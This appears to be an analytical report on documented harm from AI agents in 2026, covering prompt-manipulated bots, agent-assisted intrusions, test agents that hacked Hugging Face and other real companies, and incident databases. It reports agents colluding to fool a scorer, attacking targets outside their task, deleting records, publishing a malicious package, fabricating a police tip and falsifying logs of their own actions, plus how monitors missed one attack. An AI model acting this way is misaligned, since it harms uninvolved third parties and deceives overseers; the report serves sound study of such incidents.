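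KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, which covers an NCSC announcement of 1 December, describes how two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The result demonstrates capability and is a good reason to expect more attacks, but it isn't a documented case of harm, because the test had no victims.

### Agents turned against their owners

EchoLeak, the 2025 exploit that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data, had no known victim. By mid-2026 there were cases with victims.

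On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot to transfer about $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, gives the date and describes the bot as linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The company Bankr built and ran the bot, and the AI Incident Database lists holders of the DRB token among those harmed. The $200,000 is an estimate of the tokens' value, which can differ a good deal from what a thief can sell them for.

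On 31 May, attackers reportedly took over high-profile Instagram accounts with the help of Meta's AI support bot. Atherton groups this case with agentic systems, but an agent did the harm only if the bot itself changed who controlled an account, rather than just giving the attackers useful information. The owners lost their accounts either way, though the number of accounts and any financial losses have not been established.

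A third case involved Cline, a coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database, somebody exploited an automated process in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports, and then published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. Such an attack puts everyone who installs the software at risk. Other attempts are not known to have succeeded. In May, for example, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool.

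On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, by far the largest loss connected with any AI tool and the hardest to classify. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools all helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. Binance said it had replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets by 31 October. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) puts the amount blocked at $2.85 billion, so presumably much of the replacement money was not recovered from the thieves.

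The FBI blames North Korean hackers for the theft. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, adds that security experts believe such hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, but this belief is about their general methods. The "internal AI tool" could be an agent with access to many systems or something closer to a search engine, and it was one part of an attack that took months to prepare. It would therefore be a mistake to count the whole $6.34 billion as harm from agents.

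### How much would have happened without agents

Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies a month, breaks into five and causes $100,000 of damage to each, for a monthly total of $500,000. The gang then starts using an agent that does 90 per cent of the work. If it still attacks 100 companies a month with the same results and its members take more time off, the agent has added no harm. If the gang uses the time it saves to attack 400 companies a month with the same success rate, the damage rises to $2 million, so the agent has added $1.5 million of harm a month without using any new techniques.

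Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent for the agent's share of the work, even if exactly right, does not measure how much spying the agent added. The share would be the same whether or not the group would have carried out the attacks without the agent. A well-resourced state group could have attacked some of those 30 organisations with its own staff, but nobody outside the group can say with confidence whether it would have attacked all of them in the same month.

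JADEPUFFER is a little easier to assess. If Expel is right that the operator lacked skill, this person probably could not have carried out the attack alone. But someone else might have attacked the server anyway, since it was exposed to the internet and had well-known weaknesses, and Clark mentions older database ransom campaigns whose contact addresses recur across thousands of victims. The agent may still have made this particular attack worse, because a criminal who wants repeat business has a reason to keep the key.

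The Binance theft has a fairly close precedent. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 thieves stole $1.46 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after compromising the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit relied on. Its account mentions no AI agent. North Korea-linked groups took $2.02 billion in total that year, 51 per cent more than the year before. Large thefts that start with a developer's machine were therefore already happening, and growing, so it is hard to attribute the Binance theft to an AI tool.

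By contrast, nearly all of the loss from the trading bot is due to the agent, because the trick required a bot that could move tokens in response to messages from strangers. The Instagram takeovers fall somewhere in between, because people have long talked human support staff into handing over accounts. The case for added harm seems stronger when an attacker manipulates someone else's agent, because the agent itself is the weakness, but the financial losses clearly caused by such manipulation are still small.

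#### The Japanese figures

An eightfold rise in breach reports looks like strong evidence that AI has added harm. Several other things could have raised the number, though:

- One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients can produce hundreds of reports.
- Reports that arrive in October can concern break-ins from the summer or earlier.
- Publicity about AI attacks may lead organisations to search their systems and find intrusions they would otherwise have missed. The NCSC describes agent-driven attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so organisations may also notice a larger share of them.
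- A change in reporting rules, or in how the regulator counts, would affect the total without any change in crime.
- Attackers may have been exploiting a particular flaw in widely used software. In a post covered by The Record, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a rush of newly disclosed flaws. AI may have helped to find such flaws even where the people exploiting them used no agent.
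- Sixteen days is a short period, and people may have noticed it precisely because it was unusual.

Publicity alone is unlikely to multiply reports by eight, but a breach at one large supplier or a single flaw in popular software easily could. AI-assisted attacks probably account for some of the Japanese increase, because the timing fits the NCSC's observation of a rise since September, and two agencies on different continents are unlikely to have been misled by the same local accident. There is no basis for saying whether these attacks account for a tenth of the increase or most of it.

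The regulator could separate the explanations without much difficulty by grouping reports that stem from the same intrusion, sorting them by the date of the intrusion and publishing how the attackers got in. If 830 reports came from only 90 intrusions, the rise would look very different. Even then, the counts would not measure loss, since one report may concern a few email addresses and another a million medical files.

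#### Faster and cheaper but not new

If the weaknesses are old and the tools give attackers nothing new, as the NCSC judges, the same attacks could have happened without agents, but not all of them would have. The agency writes that a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes". Without agents, some of those keys would never have been found, because their owners would have deleted them or shut down the system first. The harm to those organisations is entirely additional, while for others agents only brought forward a break-in that would have happened anyway.

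Low cost matters for a similar reason. A human attacker skips a small company because the takings would not justify the effort, but an agent that costs almost nothing to run can make such a target worthwhile. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The prediction came true, which is some evidence for the reasoning behind it, though an agency that has predicted a rise may also be quicker to recognise one.

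The finding that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks is useful as advice, but it is not evidence about whether agents have led to more attacks.

### What a measure of added harm would need

Measuring the harm agents add means comparing actual losses with the losses that would have occurred over the same period without agents. Researchers can't observe the second figure directly, so they would have to estimate it. They would need at least a consistent count over time of all intrusions, including those with no agent involved, and some record of the resulting losses. A count of AI-assisted attacks alone can rise because existing attackers have switched tools.

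They would also need a reliable way to recognise an agent. Sysdig relied partly on speed, because the attacker corrected a failed login within 31 seconds. It also relied on the code, which was full of plain-language explanations that people seldom write for disposable commands. Both clues are sensible, but an attacker can remove the explanations, and ordinary scripts are fast too. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. If so, a falling count of agent attacks could mean that agents had become harder to detect.

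The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without agents. Researchers could look for times when some attackers lost access to agents and others did not. For instance, Anthropic banned the accounts used by GTG-1002. If an intelligence agency saw the group attack fewer organisations for several months afterwards, this would suggest that the agent had been increasing the number of attacks. If the group continued at the same rate with a different model, researchers would learn only that the models were interchangeable. They could also compare attacks before and after a framework such as Artex became available, but they would have to account for the record number of security fixes in the same months, which should have reduced losses.

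Most of the information for such a study belongs to companies with an interest in how people interpret it. Anthropic can see how attackers use Claude, but nobody else can check its figures against the original logs. Disclosing the spying campaign embarrassed the company, which makes the basic facts more credible. But Anthropic also presents the campaign as a reason to use its models for defence, and it suggests that the case "likely reflects" behaviour across other leading models, though it acknowledges that it can see only its own. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks, recommends such detection in its report and benefits from having found the first case of its kind. Expel also sells security services, and a reputation for calm assessments helps its business. Binance has an interest in attributing its loss to a patient foreign state rather than a careless employee.

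Government agencies have less commercial incentive to make the attacks sound unprecedented, and the NCSC insists that they are not novel. However, that position also fits the agency's existing advice that organisations should take basic security measures. The victims could describe the losses best, but most have said nothing publicly, and neither Anthropic nor Sysdig names any.

These sources also cover only part of attackers' activity. An AI company can watch an attacker who uses its service and ban the account, but it cannot observe someone running an open model on their own computer, so those attackers will not appear in any AI company's report, however much damage they do. The NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

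## Test agents that reached real computer systems

In July 2026 it emerged that agents run by their own developers, rather than by criminals or spies, had also broken into outside organisations' computers. The developers were testing how well the agents could hack, and several tests went beyond the sealed environments meant to contain them. The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

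### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate the share at 30 to 40 per cent in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

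From 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. It intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in shared internal software. It asked for help there, and others answered. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the software. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product.

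Most of the messages were about cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. They did not use this method at first because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed, in their reasoning, that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the scorer. One agent coordinated the work, sending out hundreds of assignments.

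The agents looked to Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined.

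Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser one. The attack was pointless even for that purpose, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One agent stopped because Hugging Face was not its assigned target, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused outright, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

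Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had attacked an outside company until that announcement. OpenAI writes that it began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and linked its agents to the intrusion a day later. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

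Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and on 4 July, when heavy agent traffic knocked out the internal software that the agents were using to communicate. The security team rebuilt that software, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

### What Hugging Face lost and had to repair

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data.

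OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents had also taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack.

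Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They then switched to an open model on the company's own computers.

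All this is actual harm, though fairly modest. Outsiders read private data, and the response took a great deal of emergency work. Neither company's statement gives a cost or identifies a Hugging Face user who lost money or files.

### An outsider with the logs

The evidence on this attack is unusually good because full logs existed and, unlike in the PocketOS and Kiro cases, outsiders read them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has a separate list of 44 incidents. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning, so they could read what the agent wrote before it acted, not only an explanation given afterwards.

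Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face, the victim, had already concluded from its own logs that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack. The two sides of an agent incident rarely have separate records that agree.

Wijk and colleagues disclose that they accepted no fee, only free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and that OpenAI agreed the seven questions with them and set the dates. Their investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did and why. But the questions did not cover how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, so the account of the damage comes from the two companies.

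OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions.

The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught those agents making errors. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

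These problems could change some of the numbers and much of the detail about how agents influenced one another, but they cast little doubt on the central facts. OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm those facts, even though they are embarrassing for OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins that Anthropic found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

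All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The agent's task was to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic's already had internet access.

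In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target and attacked the real company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's reasoning at some point identified the company as real, but the model never stopped for that reason. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had not mentioned this in July.

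Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

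An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

When Anthropic published the first three cases, it had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, so these victims would probably not have found out if Hugging Face had also noticed nothing. The same may be true of unpublished incidents inside companies.

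#### A change of verdict

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It argued that its models had attacked real systems because they had been led to think everything was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

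The company changed its mind because of experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through its run and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

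Opus 4.7 responded better. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic was judging its own models, but its later assessment is easier to believe because it is less favorable than the earlier one. The company found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had concealed its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond its exercise. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

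### A false tip and other cases

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure. In July it had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, which the company knew were real. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. On 18 July the model used the form to report having seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description, and the model had made up the sighting.

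A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), was that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

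No detective spent time on the tip, so the OECD would probably class it as a hazard. Atherton and McGregor's rules would allow it to be classed as a near-harm incident because the police's own filter stopped it.

The same disclosure covered models that exploited flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data the owners were selling. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

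Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

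### Test conditions and customer use

Whether these incidents count as real-world harms from agents depends partly on how the term is defined. The case for counting them is that Hugging Face, the owners of the 15 systems, and the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted had not agreed to take part in a test. Deleting the records also had the same effect as it would have had outside an evaluation. The rule that Kumar and colleagues apply to research on people who have not consented covers these break-ins too.

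The case against counting them is that the agents worked under conditions few customers would create. Their developers had asked them to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. OpenAI had also given many of its agents impossible tasks and enough computing time to spend days on them. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

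Some agents had also been told that they were in a simulation. Any harm they caused was still real, but it is arguably better evidence about the testers' checks than about the agents. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Anthropic's cases, although the company's own experiments weaken it for Mythos 5, and Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company. It isn't persuasive for the Hugging Face case, because the agents identified the target in their reasoning as a real outside company, and their instructions limited them to one specified flaw in another piece of software.

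It seems right to count the break-ins as realised harm from agents, separately from harm caused by products. Counting them supports the claim that agents have broken into companies unrelated to their task without a person directing them to, which is the second rung of the ladder, "it has happened". The claim covers agents that developers run for their own purposes, which matter because developers usually have the most capable models first.

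Someone who excludes these cases because the question is about products can still use them as evidence for the first rung. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the attack, so a model that customers use can behave this way without its usual safeguards. The important question is then how likely this behaviour is with those safeguards in place, and most of the evidence on that comes from the developers.

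That evidence is encouraging but limited. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that a second safeguard, which checks an agent's actions in its coding product, would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real misled the monitor too. These tests also used known cases, and a safeguard that catches those may miss new ones. People who run open models on their own computers may have no such safeguards.

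Neither view supports an estimate of how often it happens, which is the third rung. Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't apply to customers, who seldom ask an agent to attack a company. OpenAI's factor of 100 doesn't apply to them either, because it compares two ways of running a hacking test.

Tests do not always make agents look more dangerous than they are in use. The agents at OpenAI had to work for days to reach anything valuable, whereas the agent at PocketOS could easily reach the live database. We can learn little from the break-ins about the ordinary mistakes agents make in customers' own files and accounts.

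### An allegation and a finding

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law, and he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

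The break-in is well established by the two companies' statements and the METR investigation, all of which came out before California's lawsuit. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its usual safeguards did not cover the tests and that one of its teams had seen warning signs in May. The lawsuit adds claims about OpenAI's knowledge, honesty and legal responsibility rather than further evidence of harm. These claims are allegations until a court rules on them or OpenAI admits them.

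OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He was objecting more to the choice of defendant than to the account of what the agents did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said in July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not OpenAI intended it, but intent and knowledge can matter a great deal in court.

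The nuisance claim, as Boone describes it, is also about what OpenAI's conduct could do to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, whereas an incident catalogue records what has happened. If California wins on that point, the court will have found that OpenAI created an unacceptable danger, which is closer to a hazard than to realised harm. A win for OpenAI would not change the fact that the agents broke into Hugging Face. The two sides could also settle, in which case there might never be a finding.

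Official allegations can get basic facts wrong, too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. But the model behind most of the attack was in internal testing, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. A reader relying on the announcement would mistake the attack for a failure of a product on the market.

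The California case could still produce new evidence. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the early warnings or the extent of the intrusion, and a court can order a company to hand over records on all three.

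## What the incident collections contain

A few well-described cases can show that agents have done harm, but not which failures recur. To find recurring failures, researchers and officials gather cases into collections, which reduce each event to a short entry with a few labels. Two important collections are AIAAIC, an edited archive of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches social media for AI systems that seem to act against their users' wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method. The smallest collection is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

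| Collection | Entries | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | about 17,629 (September 2026) | news coverage of one event, which software labels an incident or a hazard |
| AIAAIC | 2,249 (June 2026) | an incident or controversy found in public sources |
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 (June 2026) | an alleged harm or near harm, with the reports about it |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 698 (October 2025 to March 2026) | an event shown in posts on X, in which an AI system seems to defy or deceive its user |
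| Carnegie Mellon corpus | 695 (June 2026) | a failure between people and a deployed agent, taken from AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 (September 2026) | a publicly disclosed event, attack campaign or security flaw |
| METR's list | 44 | a case in which an agent clearly went against its user's intention |

Adding these totals would make no sense because the entries are different kinds of things, and the cases in the Carnegie Mellon corpus all come from two of the other collections.

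### Databases built from public reports

The Responsible AI Collaborative, which relies on grants and donations, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group the reports about one event under a numbered ID. An ID does not indicate the event's scale. The $6.34 billion theft from Binance has one ID, as does a criminal's reported use of agents to breach more than 100 company websites. A case in which an agent finished a small programming job that a project had set aside for a newcomer to learn from has one too. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, also has one ID, while the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 have one each.

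From May to July 2026, the editors added 148 incident IDs. Atherton puts 11 of them in a group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation and 25 for political influence. The group of 11 is not limited to agents. It includes Google's allegation that a criminal enterprise used Gemini to create phishing sites, which can be done with a chatbot.

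Eleven of the 148 new IDs involve agents, but this does not show that agents cause 7 per cent of AI harm. At least 15 of the IDs concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Editors also number events in the order they process them, so the same batch includes an earthquake warning system that reportedly failed in February 2023.

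The AI Incident Database published its next roundup, for August to October, on 6 November. By the middle of that month, its incident numbers had reached 1828, 210 higher than at the end of the July batch. Agents account for a much larger share of the new incidents. The database's index of agent systems lists at least 50 incidents numbered after that batch, compared with about 18 from all the years before. Some of the increase comes from attackers using tools such as Artex, and some comes from disclosure. About ten of the 50 incidents concern OpenAI's own agents, and the company was searching its records and publishing what it found during this period. The editors may also have become more consistent about tagging agents.

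AIAAIC's editors work in much the same way, but they also accept controversies, so an entry can be a dispute about a system that has harmed nobody. This is probably one reason AIAAIC is larger. Both archives depend heavily on press reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours novel, emotive or fatal events, and that technical failures with modest consequences tend to go unreported. Many agent failures are of this second kind.

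Software, rather than human editors, compiles the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It takes articles from the news-tracking service Event Registry, groups those about the same event, and generates a summary, a set of labels and a justification. The monitor held about 16,299 incidents and hazards in early July 2026 and, according to the OECD, about 17,629 by mid-September, an increase of roughly 20 a day. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day over the summer. The OECD describes its monitor as tracking "media discourse" and does not present the entries as its official view. The monitor is a quick and very broad way to follow press coverage of AI.

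### Labels that software assigns

The monitor is less reliable as a record of harm. The OECD entry *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* describes a laboratory benchmark. Researchers from the University of California, Riverside, Microsoft, Nvidia and elsewhere found that agents operating a desktop computer often pursued their tasks blindly, deleting databases or disabling firewalls. This is demonstrated capability, and it affected nobody outside the experiment. The monitor still labels it an incident, with the generated explanation that the findings "demonstrate realized harm".

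An entry from 9 July 2026 has the headline "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company". It is based on a claim in a viral Reddit post that an unnamed company had dismissed more than 90 per cent of its developers because the model could handle most of their work. The entry's explanation includes the words "unverified and anonymous" but still treats the job losses as realised harm. The entry also gives the model the monitor's highest autonomy label, although in the story executives decided on the layoffs.

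Anyone could correct the first error by checking an article about the benchmark against the OECD's definitions. The second is harder to fix, because no one could tell from the post alone whether the layoffs happened. The AI Incident Database also lists unproven allegations, but its editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most of the titles.

Similar mistakes are easy to find. Of 16 consecutive entries dated 8 and 9 July, 14 are labelled as incidents. Besides the layoffs, these include a study in which more than 200 physicians in Spain often trusted wrong AI advice, and a flaw that researchers at the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. Neither entry identifies anyone who was harmed, so both look like hazards under the OECD's definitions. Sixteen entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the OECD's count of incidents is too high.

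Filtering the monitor by autonomy does not isolate agents either, because the "high-action autonomy" label appears on meeting note-taking software and on a chatbot that cited Russian disinformation. A single entry can also cover hundreds of events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* counts more than 300 incidents from the Loss of Control Observatory as one.

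Researchers at MIT have begun to test whether language models can label incidents as well as experts. Their AI Incident Tracker uses a model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by severity, cause and type of risk. For the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified 10 incidents in five ways and then agreed on a final answer for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

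The two experts often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The experts scored 0.31 on the severity of harm, which is conventionally called "fair" agreement, and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, which is called "moderate".

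Several models did at least that well on severity. Four of the eight scored below zero on the EU risk level, so they agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on all five classifications.

MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the experts', but this result is weaker than it sounds. The human standard was low, and the models had an easier comparison because the researchers scored them against the agreed answers but scored the experts against each other. The researchers also developed the clearer instructions, which Opus 4.6 had proposed, on the same 10 incidents they used for the final test. With so few incidents, one changed answer moves some of the scores by ten percentage points. The researchers plan a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

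A chart of "severe" AI harm over time therefore depends on judgements that two experts only loosely agree on. The MIT test also does not address the layoffs problem. The experts and the models worked only from the reports they were given, so the test measured how well they classified the reports, not whether the reports were true.

### Collections made for agents

Three groups of researchers have built collections around agents or autonomous behaviour to answer questions that the general archives handle badly.

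Wang and colleagues studied how interactions between agents and people go wrong. They searched the 3,754 entries in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked sources and excluded 255, leaving a corpus of 695. Of the excluded entries, 135 did not involve an agent as the researchers defined it, 52 did not involve an actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a problem that did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

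To check the search, the researchers read 280 of the 2,775 entries it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the corpus. If the rest contain the same proportion, the search missed about 230 incidents in total, a third as many as the 695 in the corpus. So 695 is a poor estimate even of how many such cases the two archives hold.

The missed cases are less of a problem for the study's main product, a list of 12 ways in which interaction fails, because all 23 fitted the existing list. Wang and colleagues group the 12 failure modes by whether they occur during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, or over time. In a "boundary violation", for example, the agent reaches or acts beyond what its user understood they had delegated. Because every mode occurs at both low and high autonomy, the researchers infer that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure, for instance by making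 it harder to undo, but doesn't create entirely new kinds.

METR's collection contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, whether or not anyone was harmed. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR identified more than 100 solutions in those tests as cheating but listed only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 21 cases come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in a METR assessment supplied the last two anonymously.

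Nearly half of the list therefore comes from Anthropic's reports. This reflects how much the company publishes and is not evidence that its models behave worse than others. METR also depends on AI companies for access to their models and for information about cases that nobody else can see.

METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. That finding partly reflects how the cases were collected, because an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to appear on such a list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies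 missed or did not report.

The Loss of Control Observatory avoids depending on either journalists or AI companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked instead at what users post on X. They were interested in scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or deployers want. Their method has four steps:

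1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with signs of misbehaviour or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence out of 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
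4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, leaving 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

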